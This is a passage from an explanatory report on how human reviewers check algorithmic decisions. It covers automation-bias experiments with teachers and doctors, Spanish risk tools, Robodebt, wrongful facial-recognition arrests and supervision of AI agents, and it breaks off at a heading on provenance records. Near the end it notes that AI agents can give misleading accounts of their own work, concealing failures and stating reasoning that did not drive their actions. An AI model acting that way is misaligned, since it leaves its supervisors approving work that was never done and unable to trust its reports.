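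Some reviewers seem to spot doubtful cases unaided. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied staff who screened calls to a child maltreatment hotline using a risk score. The staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was a wrong estimate of the risk, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The simple model cannot produce this result because its reviewer doesn't know which cases the system is likely to get wrong.

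Reviewing only the cases where the system is unsure can miss a false entry in a credit file, because the system may give a confident score based on that entry.

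## Experiments on whether reviewers catch a system's errors

In most experiments on reviewers, researchers give people a set of cases with a system's advice, make some of the advice wrong on purpose, and record how often people follow the wrong advice. In most of these studies, professionals followed a large share of it. In some, people also rejected much of the correct advice, so a remedy that only makes reviewers more suspicious could do harm.

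### The same wrong mark from a colleague or an AI

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested whether 1,339 Greek schoolteachers would correct a wrong mark. Each teacher saw one student's exercise, a list of which of its five answers were correct, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. For some teachers, four answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and 5 was too harsh. For the others, only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and 5 was too lenient. The researchers randomly told teachers either that a colleague had given the mark or that an AI system had. The teachers then entered the mark they thought the work deserved.

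The outcome, which the researchers call the grading fairness gap, is the distance between the teacher's mark and the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 in place would have a gap of 3 points.

| Proposed mark | Average gap, mark from "colleague" | Average gap, mark from "AI" | Difference after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.39 | 1.59 | 0.30 larger with AI |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.94 | 1.82 | 0.12 smaller with AI (not statistically significant) |

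In the study's headline result, the AI label made the gap 22% larger when the mark was too harsh. This is the adjusted difference of 0.30 divided by 1.39, where the adjustment accounts for differences between the teachers, such as their subject, county and experience. The unadjusted difference between the two averages is 0.20, or about 14%. By either measure, the label moved the average mark by less than a third of a point out of ten.

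The label made no clear difference when the mark was too lenient, though the margin of error is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. However, a combined analysis found that the label's effect depended on whether the mark was too harsh or too lenient.

The label also mattered less than the proposed mark. Even with the correct answers in front of them, teachers who thought a colleague had been too harsh gave marks that were on average 1.39 points from the fair one. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, supposedly from either an AI system or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general readiness to accept advice.

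Teachers deferred to a harsh AI but not a lenient one. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* (2026), Megalokonomou explains this by saying that people take strictness as a sign of competence. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect. Teachers rated the grader's ability only after they had chosen a mark, so they may have been justifying a choice already made. The paper is also inconsistent. It reports that teachers rated the AI's ability below a colleague's in both situations, but it attributes most of the harsh-mark effect to the AI label being associated with higher perceived ability.

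The label affected harsh marks among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees, humanities teachers and those confident with technology. The effect was small and not statistically significant among older teachers, those without postgraduate degrees, science teachers and those less confident with technology. Some of these estimates overlap, so the differences between groups are uncertain, but the results don't support the idea that people comfortable with technology make better reviewers.

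Teachers corrected harsh grading errors less when they believed an AI had made them. Harsh errors are the kind that hurt the affected person. A student who gets 5 instead of 8 is in much the same position as an applicant whom a lender wrongly refuses.

### Doctors with wrong advice

Most of the other experiments come from medicine. Sánchez describes a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

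*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Atman, Uludag and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test with 20 radiology residents, who are doctors training in the specialty. The residents read 15 invented cases with an AI estimate of cancer risk and recommended a next step, such as a biopsy or a routine check in a year.

| Reviewers | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
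|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues: inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Dratsch and colleagues: moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Dratsch and colleagues: very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Atman and colleagues: early-stage residents | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Atman and colleagues: advanced residents | 90.7% | 89.3% |

Experience helped in both studies, but Dratsch's most experienced radiologists still misread more than half of the mammograms for which the advice was wrong, while Atman's advanced residents were hardly affected. The way the cases were presented may explain this difference. Atman and colleagues gave residents written descriptions of the images, and the wrong estimates were at least 33 percentage points away from the sound ones, so a trained reader could see that the estimate did not fit the description. Dratsch's radiologists had to interpret the images themselves,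 which leaves more room for doubt. With only ten residents in each group, chance could also account for part of the difference.

The early-stage residents made mistakes that could harm patients. When the case described a cancer, they recommended the right next step 92% of the time when the system's estimate was correct and 48% of the time when it was wrong.

These figures compare right advice with wrong advice, so they combine the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice. A comparison with unaided work separates the two. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez also describes, ten readers from the British breast-screening service examined 60 mammograms with and without AI. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The cancers they missed with the AI were errors of omission, and they would have caught many of them without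 it. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors in the test set, and ten readers is a small sample.

A larger study points the same way. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI advice pushed accuracy significantly below its baseline. Correct advice raised the chance of an accurate decision by a factor of ten. (That figure presumably refers to odds, since a probability can rise tenfold only if it starts below 10%.)

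*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate their output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT (running GPT-4o). Half could see the model's original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

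Assessors scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians with unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. Consulting ChatGPT was voluntary, and about 70% of the physicians did so, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician.

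The 14-point average loss understates the effect of a wrong recommendation, because the group with flawed advice received it in only three of six cases. If the whole loss came from those three cases, it averaged about 28 points on them.

Every physician in the trial had taken the course, so the result shows that training did not prevent the problem, but not whether training reduced it. The trial also had no group without AI, so part of the difference could come from good advice helping one group. An earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, summarised by Sánchez, suggests that this part may be small. In it, 50 physicians worked through complex cases and had median scores of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The Pakistani trial's registered protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50 participants, six more than the results cover, which would matter if more of the missing six came from one group than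 from the other.

People can also doubt advice and still accept it. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 21 short cases to 68 online panel members who said they were nurses or physicians, mostly nurses. The AI's recommendation was wrong in 11 of the cases. Participants accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16% of the right ones.

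Participants trusted the wrong recommendations about 0.8 points less than the right ones on a seven-point scale. After each case they learned whether the advice had been correct, so they could have discovered that the system was wrong more often than right. Choudhury and colleagues conclude that lower trust in a wrong recommendation does not necessarily lead people to reject it.

### People who give AI too little weight

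Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found nearly the opposite problem in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. They paid untrained people online to judge whether statements were true or false, and showed them GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. The estimates were calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the statements given a 90% probability were true.

Let *x* be the probability that the AI displays and *V(x)* the share of people who then judge the statement correctly. Someone who always sided with the AI would be right with probability *x* when *x* is above one half, and 1 − *x* when it is below. People therefore give the AI too little weight whenever

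V(x) < max(x, 1 − x)

Whenever the AI was confident, people who could see its estimate did worse than if they had followed it blindly. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this almost entirely to people's overconfidence in what they knew or had found out, and hardly at all to distrust of the AI. They calculate that at least 7.7% of people's wrong answers came from badly combining the AI's estimate with their own information.

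Participants also put in less effort when the AI was confident, as the checking model in the previous section would predict, but this reduced their accuracy only slightly. Reviewers can apparently put in less effort and still rely too much on their own opinions.

This result is compatible with the medical ones, because a person can catch many of an AI's errors and still be less accurate than the AI. Suppose an AI judges 100 statements and gets 95 right, and a person overrides it 12 times, three times when it was wrong and nine times when it was right. He has caught three of the five errors, a larger share than most of the doctors caught, but his accuracy is only 89%. If these were decisions about people, he would have corrected the decisions for three people and introduced errors for nine others.

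Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, for their task, the best arrangement is to let the AI decide the cases where it is confident and leave the uncertain ones to people. A second round of the experiment confirmed this, and the accuracy of all five arrangements they tried was within 1.6 percentage points of what they had predicted. Showing people the AI's estimate on the uncertain cases brought almost no further benefit.

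In a revision dated August 2026, they also estimated what would happen if the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-4o. The best arrangement would still leave some statements to people, but it would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. The estimate is for fact-checking by laypeople with no special knowledge of the statements, so it does not cover a reviewer who can call the applicant and learn something not in the system's data.

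Trained professionals can also give too little weight to AI. In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) gave 372 Danish primary care physicians written cases of suspected urinary tract infection. The physicians made an initial assessment, received a diagnostic signal and then assessed the case again. Some read that the signal was an AI prediction, and others read that it was the result of a dipstick, a routine urine test. The two signals were equally accurate, but the physicians changed their beliefs 41% less in response to the AI, and about a third largely ignored it.

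The physicians were sceptical of the AI, but those who did use it treated its positive and negative results as equally informative, which they were not. They also treated a second signal as new evidence when it only repeated the AI's result. As a result, they prescribed more antibiotics with the AI signal than with the dipstick.

The Danish study compared an AI with a test that physicians commonly use, whereas the Greek teachers compared an AI with an unnamed colleague. A bare prediction may also be easier to discount than a complete diagnosis in fluent prose, like those ChatGPT gave the physicians in Pakistan. The weight reviewers give AI therefore seems to depend on what it replaces and how it presents its advice, so "people over-rely on AI" is too simple a summary.

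### Warnings

A remedy has to be judged by its effect on both how often reviewers accept wrong recommendations and how often they accept correct ones. The second rate matters more as systems improve. Suppose a remedy reduces acceptance of wrong recommendations from 50% to 30% and of correct ones from 95% to 92%. In an experiment with 50 wrong and 50 correct recommendations, reviewers would catch ten more errors and reject one or two more correct recommendations, which looks like a clear success. In an office where only five in 100 recommendations are wrong, they would catch one more error and reject about three more correct recommendations.

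One simple remedy is to warn reviewers that the system makes errors. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked 175 university students to diagnose an invented disease by judging whether tissue samples had more dark or light cells. An AI advised them on 60 samples and was wrong on ten, all with the same 40/60 mix of dark and light cells. One group read beforehand that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about its accuracy.

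When the system's advice was wrong, students who had read nothing about its accuracy made more errors in the second half of the assisted task than in the first. Students who had read that 20% of the advice was wrong made about as many of these errors in both halves, and significantly fewer than the uninformed group in the second half. The increase among uninformed students is one of the few direct signs that people accept more wrong advice as they get used to a system, although it comes from a single session.

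Vicente and Matute conclude that stressing errors works better than stressing accuracy, but this experiment does little to support that conclusion because the two informed groups did not differ significantly from each other.

The uninformed students followed the AI even though they had noticed that it made mistakes. When the researchers asked them afterwards how often it had been wrong, they answered 22% on average, closer to the true 17% than either of the informed groups. A reviewer can know roughly how often a system errs without knowing which of its outputs to reject.

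In a second experiment, people who read a general warning that AI can make errors and be biased were less likely to carry the AI's bias into later decisions they made alone. In a third, the warning again helped somewhat, but people who had the AI still made more errors than people who had worked without it. The main measure in the first experiment covered only the samples on which the advice was wrong, so it does not show whether warned students also rejected more good advice.

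In Monash Business School's account of the teacher study, Megalokonomou also doubts that telling people AI can be wrong is enough. She thinks they need to learn how and when their own judgment is likely to fail, and her team is developing a course for teachers based on that idea. The Pakistani trial gives reason to be cautious about courses, though its training taught physicians about language models in general, not about their own tendency to defer.

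### Second opinions, explanations and deciding first

A more specific warning identifies which outputs the reviewer should doubt. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. This rating was the average of ratings from three other language models.

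Qazi and colleagues report that physicians with the extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is about half the amount by which flawed advice lowered physicians' scores in the earlier trial, though the two trials used different models and participants. The score averages cases with sound and flawed advice, so it does not separate the gain on wrong recommendations from any loss on right ones. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so either could account for most of the improvement.

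The planted errors may have made the traffic light look more effective than it would be in practice. The researchers inserted the mistakes into ChatGPT's recommendations, so the other three models were not especially likely to repeat them and could easily flag them. If several models learned from similar data and share a mistake, the light would be green when it should be red. The Danish physicians treated a repeated signal as new evidence, which suggests that such a green light might reassure a reviewer more than it should.

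Another approach is to show the reviewer why the system gave its answer. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, asked 200 people to classify prices with AI advice and showed some of them which features of the item had influenced the AI's output. They counted how often people abandoned a correct judgment for wrong advice and how often they corrected a mistake by following correct advice.

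The explanations made the system seem more transparent, which directly reduced people's acceptance of wrong advice but also led them to think the AI more competent and hold it more responsible for the outcome. Both of these beliefs were associated with accepting more wrong advice. The researchers found no comparable effects on the acceptance of correct advice. This suggests that explanations lead people to reject little good advice, but may not do much to improve how they check the advice.

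Vicente and Matute cite a 2024 review and meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which also found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. Sánchez points out that explanations of this kind are approximations that software computes after the prediction, and that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same output. A reviewer who finds an explanation persuasive may be no better at spotting a wrong answer.

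These studies tested explanations, and their results may not apply to provenance. A list of the features that lowered an applicant's score could persuade a loan officer that the score was sound. The source and date of each entry in the applicant's data would let the officer check whether the entry was accurate.

Reviewers could also record their own judgment before seeing the system's. Sánchez proposes this as part of well-calibrated reliance, but does not present it as a finding. In the Danish experiment, every physician assessed the case first and then gave the AI little weight. Deciding first may have contributed to that, but the experiment cannot show whether it did, because no physician saw the signal from the start.

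Requiring reviewers to decide before they see the system's advice may make them less willing to accept it when it is right. Agarwal's fact-checkers already gave too much weight to their own information, and writing down an answer first could strengthen that tendency. To test this, researchers would have to randomly assign some reviewers to decide first, then report separately how often reviewers accepted right and wrong advice. Deciding first also adds time to every case, and deployers often introduce AI to save time.

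### What planted errors can show about daily work

Errors are far more common in these experiments than in most offices. The advice was wrong in 30% of Dratsch's test cases, half of the cases in the two trials with flawed ChatGPT advice, and more than half of Choudhury's. In the checking model, a reviewer has less reason to look for errors when they are rare, so professionals at work might catch a smaller share than these participants did, though there would also be far fewer errors to catch. These studies' percentages therefore cannot be used to estimate how many people a deployed system would harm.

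The participants also had little at stake. Goulas and colleagues gave €0.50 to charity for each completed survey, and no student's real mark depended on the answer. Teachers and doctors may be more careful with real students and patients, but they also have more cases to get through and are more tired. Goulas and colleagues accept that such conditions could either increase deference to AI or prompt more independent judgment.

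The experiments were easier than real work in one respect. A written case usually contains everything a person needs to spot the mistake, and the Greek teachers had a list of the correct answers. A loan officer who sees a false debt in a file has nothing to compare it with. These studies measure how often reviewers fail to use evidence they have, so errors missed because the evidence is absent would add to the ones these participants missed.

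Most of the studies also lasted only one session, so they cannot show how months of use affect a reviewer. Vicente and Matute's uninformed students accepted more wrong advice as the session went on, but trust fell slightly over the 21 cases in Choudhury's study. Choudhury's participants received feedback after every case, which may explain the difference, but few loan officers get similar feedback.

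Experiments in real workplaces avoid some of these problems. The largest in Sánchez's review is MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women in a breast-screening programme to either AI-supported reading of their mammograms or the standard reading by two radiologists. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and the reading workload fell by 44%. Cancers found between screening rounds, which would include many that both the AI and the radiologist had missed, were no more common with AI support (1.55 per 1,000, compared with 1.76).

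Radiologists may therefore be easy to mislead in a laboratory and still find more cancers with AI than without it. The trial compared two complete ways of reading mammograms, and its totals do not show how often radiologists overruled the AI when it was wrong. If the AI made few enough errors, the totals could improve even while radiologists caught a smaller share of those errors.

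## Records of human review in deployed systems

Outsiders often judge human review by its agreement rate, the share of cases in which the reviewer kept the system's output. The rate is easy to calculate, but it is little evidence of how carefully anyone checked. Investigations and court cases provide more detail about what happened, but mostly for decisions that had already gone wrong.

### Two Spanish risk tools

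Prisons in Catalonia have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate, among other risks, whether a prisoner will reoffend. Staff rate the prisoner on up to 43 factors, such as violent history and education, and a statistical formula converts the ratings into a low, medium or high risk level. The result is used in decisions on temporary leave and parole. About 100 of the roughly 750 people who work with the tool are "validators" who decide whether the risk level fits the information entered, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*.

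Published figures differ on how often staff overrule the algorithm. Jordi Camps, who headed rehabilitation services for the prison administration, told AlgorithmWatch that the validators' level matched the algorithm's "in 95% of cases, if not more". He told Pascual (2021), for the El País article *RisCanvi*, that staff changed the level in only 1% of cases. The magazine Telos cites a count in the newspaper La Vanguardia that staff had contradicted the algorithm in 3.2% of 89,638 uses, or about 2,900 times.

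All three figures measure agreement with the score, not agreement about what should happen to the prisoner. Camps pointed out that a high risk does not prevent release and a low risk does not guarantee it. A prison psychologist told Pascual that staff might respond to a high risk by shortening leave or adding an electronic tag. A validator could therefore accept every score and still use judgment about the consequences.

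Staff also supply much of the input to the score. If a psychologist thinks a prisoner is less impulsive than his file suggests, she can give him a lower rating for impulsiveness, and the formula may then produce the level she had in mind. The log would show agreement even though her judgment had changed the result.

The other Spanish tool, VioGén, helps police estimate the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. Officers fill in a questionnaire, and the resulting score influences how much protection a woman gets. *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an external audit by Eticas, reports that officers kept the automatic score in 95% of cases and concludes that the decision is in effect left to an algorithm.

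AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* attributes the 95% figure to a 2014 study, and The Markup's *Police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022) adds that Eticas had only limited data. Spain's interior ministry has since introduced a revised system, VioGén 2, according to Telos, so the figure may not describe what officers do now. Both AlgorithmWatch and The Markup describe officers raising a score, and neither mentions lowering one. If officers can only raise scores, the 95% includes any cases where they thought the score was too high.

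In 2022, VioGén rated the risk to Lobna Hemid, in Madrid, as low. Police accepted the rating and she went home without further protection. Her husband killed her seven weeks later, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024). Telos cites a New York Times investigation that found 247 women had been killed after VioGén assessed them. These deaths don't show how often officers should have overruled the score, partly because the count excludes women who came to no further harm. The Star also reports that the system has reduced repeat attacks overall.

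Only 35% of women knew their VioGén risk score, according to Eticas. A woman who saw the score and the answers behind it might notice that an officer had left out a threat, and say so in time to change her protection. Seeing the record would help less if the questionnaire did not cover what she knew. According to Telos, the Eticas audit found that VioGén did not account for factors such as economic dependence or fear that a woman had not expressed.

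### What a 97% agreement rate can hide

Suppose two reviewers each handle 1,000 cases, 40 of which the system gets wrong, and each overrides the system in 30 cases. One reads every file and overrides only when he finds a mistake, while the other picks 30 cases at random to appear to be doing his job.

| | Careful reviewer | Careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the system | 97% | 97% |
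| System's errors corrected | 30 of 40 | about 1 of 40 |
| Correct outputs changed to wrong ones | 0 | about 29 |
| Wrong decisions at the end | 10 | about 68 |

A reviewer and a system can also agree often without the reviewer copying the system. If each independently rates 90% of prisoners as low risk and 10% as high, they will agree 82% of the time by chance. They will agree more often if they use the same information and weigh it similarly. Carlos Castillo, a computer scientist who has studied RisCanvi, told Pascual that people given the 43 factors perform about as well as the tool. ICREA's profile of his research, *Carlos Castillo Ocaranza*, describes the tool as comparable in accuracy to human experts but more lenient.

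An agreement rate becomes more useful when the system's error rate is also known, because a reviewer can't correct more errors than he overrides:

share of errors corrected ≤ (1 − agreement rate) ÷ error rate

In the example, a reviewer can correct at most 75% of the system's errors (3% ÷ 4%), and the careful reviewer does correct 75%. If the system were wrong in 30% of cases, a reviewer who agreed with it 97% of the time could correct at most a tenth of its errors.

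In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) compared RisCanvi's classifications with what happened to 1,881 people released in 2019, of whom 29% returned to prison for a new crime within five years. The tool failed to flag 84.3% of those who returned and wrongly flagged 5.2% of those who did not. It misclassified 28.5% of the whole group. If staff changed 3.2% of these classifications and every change was right, they would correct about 11% of the errors.

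That calculation is only a rough guide because it combines an override rate from one set of cases with an error rate from another. It also doesn't mean that staff were careless. A prisoner's file does not reveal whether he will reoffend, so any reviewer would have missed many of these errors. *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit by Dribia Data Research commissioned by the Catalan authorities, explains that the tool's thresholds are set to keep false alarms low, even if that means missing some people who will reoffend. Overruling individual scores can do little to correct a threshold that is wrong for the purpose.

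To tell careful reviewers from careless ones, a deployer would need to check whether the reviewers' overrides were right and have someone independently reassess a sample of the cases in which they agreed with the system. Recording reviewers' opinions before they see the score would show how often the score changes their minds. The time they spend and the documents they open are weaker evidence, since they can open a file without reading it.

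Knowing which cases reviewers override would also help. Singh and Castillo trained 78 models of roughly equal accuracy and found that they all gave the same prediction for nearly 70% of the people released in 2019. For the rest, the prediction depended on which model the prison service chose. A careful reviewer's overrides would probably cluster among these doubtful cases, while random overrides would not. Singh and Castillo propose giving each person the lowest risk that any of the models assigns.

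Outcomes are an imperfect test of who was right. If staff accept a high rating and keep a prisoner under close supervision, his good behaviour may mean that the rating was wrong or that the supervision worked. Antonio Andrés-Pueyo, one of RisCanvi's creators, makes this point about violence inside prison in Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025).

Reviewers also need to understand the scores they are asked to approve. An audit described by Euronews (2024) found that frontline staff were confused about how RisCanvi arrives at a risk level. Dribia Data Research examined the running code and found that the short version of the test used a threshold of 0.97 for the risk of breaching the terms of a sentence, while the documentation gave 3.20. Even a careful validator who checked a score against the documentation could therefore have reached the wrong conclusion.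 The auditors found no record of how the developers had trained the newer part of the system, and anyone with questions about the code depended on one consultant at an outside supplier.

An agreement rate also leaves out reviews that never took place. Ara reports that 7,302 prisoners were involved in violent incidents in Catalan prisons between 2017 and 2022, and that 5,785 of them had no valid risk assessment at the time. Some had only just arrived, and others' assessments had expired after six months. In March 2024, a prisoner at Mas d'Enric killed a cook. Staff had assessed him 14 times since 2016 but not after he punched another prisoner the previous October, according to Catalan News' *Mas d'Enric prison broke recidivism protocol for inmate who killed staff member*.

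The Catalan justice department planned to recalibrate RisCanvi in 2025. In June 2026, Singh and Castillo wrote that the model in operation was still based on logistic regression, the method introduced in the 2017 revision. They add that prisoners and the staff who assess them usually cannot see the scoring rule. According to AlgorithmWatch, a prisoner would also find it hard to appeal against a score, because judges regard the decision as the prison administration's.

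### Denials signed in bulk

Very short review times can be more informative than agreement rates. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna were signing off denials of payment in batches, without opening patients' files. Their signatures served as the human review of claims that software had picked out because the test or treatment did not match the insurer's list of accepted diagnoses.

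Cigna disputed the report and said the process was a routine way to check codes on relatively cheap procedures. The defence has some merit, because a reviewer may not need a patient's medical file to see that two codes don't match, though only the file might show that the patient had an unusual reason for the test or that her doctor had entered the wrong code. Patients sued Cigna in California later that year, arguing that its doctors had not individually reviewed their claims.

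A patient who received such a denial could learn little from it about how the decision was made. If the letter had stated that software selected her claim because of a particular diagnosis code, and that no doctor had opened her file, she could have asked her own doctor whether the code was right.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used fixed rules and simple arithmetic rather than AI, but it shows the risk of removing a human check and leaving affected people to find mistakes. Between 2015 and 2019, the welfare agency compared the income people had reported with tax office records and could demand money back if the two did not match.

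The comparison was flawed because benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, while the tax records usually gave a total for a longer period. When someone did not supply detailed evidence of their earnings, the system spread the total evenly across the fortnights.

Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. She correctly reports no income while claiming. The system divides her annual total of A$13,000 by 26 to get A$500 a fortnight. She then appears to have concealed A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights she was on benefits, and she receives a bill although she owes nothing.

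Before Robodebt, officers investigated such mismatches by hand and could ask employers for records. Under the scheme, the agency expected people to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips from several years earlier. They could still ask for a review or appeal to a tribunal, so human checks were mostly limited to those who objected.

The early letters told people that their reported income differed from the tax office's figures and asked them to confirm or correct the information online. Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman criticised the letters in 2017 as unclear. Someone who confirmed that her annual income was right might not have realised that the system would average it. Some people missed the letters because they had moved, and first heard of the debt from a collector or when the government kept their tax refund.

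Telling people where their debt figures came from would have exposed many of these errors sooner. If the agency had told the student in one sentence that it had divided her annual income by 26, she would have seen what was wrong without needing to understand any software. Of the cases in this section, Robodebt is the strongest evidence for showing people the input data and what the system did with it.

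But the case also shows that exposing a flawed method may achieve little by itself. People worked out the averaging and complained publicly from late 2016, and the following year tribunal members rejected individual debts based on it. The scheme continued until November 2019, when the government conceded in a court case that it had no valid basis for a debt calculated this way. A royal commission reported in 2023 that officials had received legal advice casting doubt on the method as early as 2014. The government refunded the money it had collected and in 2025 agreed to a further settlement with the people affected.

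Correcting individual debts did not stop the scheme because the same rule kept producing new ones. For each person who proved her bill was wrong, others paid because they lacked the payslips or assumed the government was right.

### Arrests after facial recognition matches

In January 2020, police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Facial recognition software had compared a poor-quality image from the shop's security camera with a database of photographs and returned his old driving licence photo as a possible match. The police document reporting this included a warning that the match was only a lead and did not justify an arrest.

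Investigators then showed six photographs, including one of Williams, to a security contractor who had seen the footage but not the theft, and she picked him. Her choice mostly repeated the software's comparison, although it looked like independent confirmation. The search had selected Williams because he resembled the man in the image, so someone working from the same image was likely to choose him too. More reviewers would not have helped much if they had all compared the same two pictures.

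Police did not tell Williams at first that software had led them to him. He found out during questioning, when he held the security image beside his face and a detective said the computer must have got it wrong. Police held him for about 30 hours, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

If Williams had known the source of the match, he could have said at once that he was not the man in the image and shown where he had been that day. But police rarely warn suspects before arresting them. Telling him afterwards could have shortened his detention, but only someone who saw the evidence before the arrest could have prevented it. The judge asked to approve the warrant had that chance, and needed to know how poor the image was and that the witness had not seen the crime.

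Under a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit's police agreed not to arrest anyone based only on a facial recognition match or on a photo line-up that followed directly from one. They must therefore look for evidence from another source, such as a phone's location, which can contradict the match in a way that a second look at the photograph cannot.

By January 2025, the *Washington Post* had identified at least eight people in the United States whom police had wrongfully arrested after a facial recognition match, and further cases have come to light since. Calculating an error rate would require knowing how many searches police ran and how many arrests followed. The count is probably also too low, because defendants often don't learn that police used the software.

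### Doctors working without the AI again

Reviewers may also lose the ability to find errors, as Bainbridge feared operators of automated plants would. A 2025 study of Polish colonoscopy centres is among the few to test for this in routine work. The researchers compared examinations that doctors performed without AI before and after their centres introduced software that highlights possible growths on the screen. After the software arrived, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in a smaller share of the unaided examinations.

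The fall is consistent with a loss of skill or attention, but the study was observational, so something else may explain it. For instance, the patients examined without AI after its introduction may have differed from the earlier ones, or the doctors may have been busier. A comparison with similar centres that had not introduced AI would have helped to rule out a general decline.

The study also measured how well doctors worked alone, which is different from how well they check a system. A doctor who has become worse at finding growths could still be good at dismissing false alarms. But noticing a growth that the software has missed takes much the same skill as finding one without the software, so a real decline would make errors of omission more likely.

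### People who supervise AI agents

An AI agent carries out a series of steps towards a goal, such as editing files or sending messages, and may prompt its user to approve some of them. The user then reviews a stream of proposed actions rather than a single score. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that this work weakens the abilities it requires.

"Approval fatigue" is when people asked to approve one step after another stop paying attention to what they are approving. An agent can also produce plans, reasoning and records of its use of other software faster than anyone can read them, and the user is usually trying to get her own work done at the same time.

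Some of the paper's most specific evidence comes from research by Dhanorkar and colleagues on experienced software developers who supervise coding agents. The developers used shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, or assuming code was correct because it passed its tests. They also became "cognitively distant" from the code they had to review, which made even simple faults harder to find and fix.

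These shortcuts are often sensible. A developer who reread every line might save no time by using an agent, and tests catch many mistakes. But the agent and the reviewer may depend on the same incomplete test, much as the Detroit investigators and their witness depended on the same image.

Mitchell and colleagues review other people's research and present no new measurements. Some of their evidence is self-reported, and some is about people who use AI to write or solve problems, not people assigned to oversee it. The evidence makes it plausible that people check less over time, but it does not compare how many errors a supervisor misses in the first week and in the sixth month. Developers can also often run the code to see whether it works, feedback that loan officers rarely get.

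Companies train language models partly on human feedback, so Mitchell and colleagues also warn that using approvals from tired supervisors may teach later systems to repeat the mistakes those supervisors let through. A conventional risk score would not have this effect. The researchers recommend pausing at important decisions, rotating supervisors before their attention fails, and having them regularly practice doing the work without the agent.

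AI agents can give misleading accounts of their own behaviour, including reports that conceal failures and stated reasoning that did not drive their actions. A supervisor who reads only the agent's summary may approve work the agent never did, so she needs a log that the agent did not write.

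## How the provenance of a single decision is recorded and explained

A lender can tell a refused applicant what produced the decision only if it kept a record. Suppose Marta applies for a £6,000 loan on 17 March 2026. The lender's scoring system rates applicants from 0 to 1, with higher scores for people who seem more likely to repay. Marta scores 0.41, below the minimum of 0.45, so the lender refuses her.

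The lender had switched from version 3.1 of the system to version 3.2 two weeks earlier, and version 3.1 would have given Marta 0.47. Both versions used a credit bureau's figure of £1,400 for her monthly income, but she now earns £2,100. With the right income, version 3.2 would have given her 0.48. She would therefore have got the loan if the lender had kept version 3.1 or used the right income. A record that covered only the version or only the income would omit one of the two reasons she was refused.

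### The parts of a PROV record

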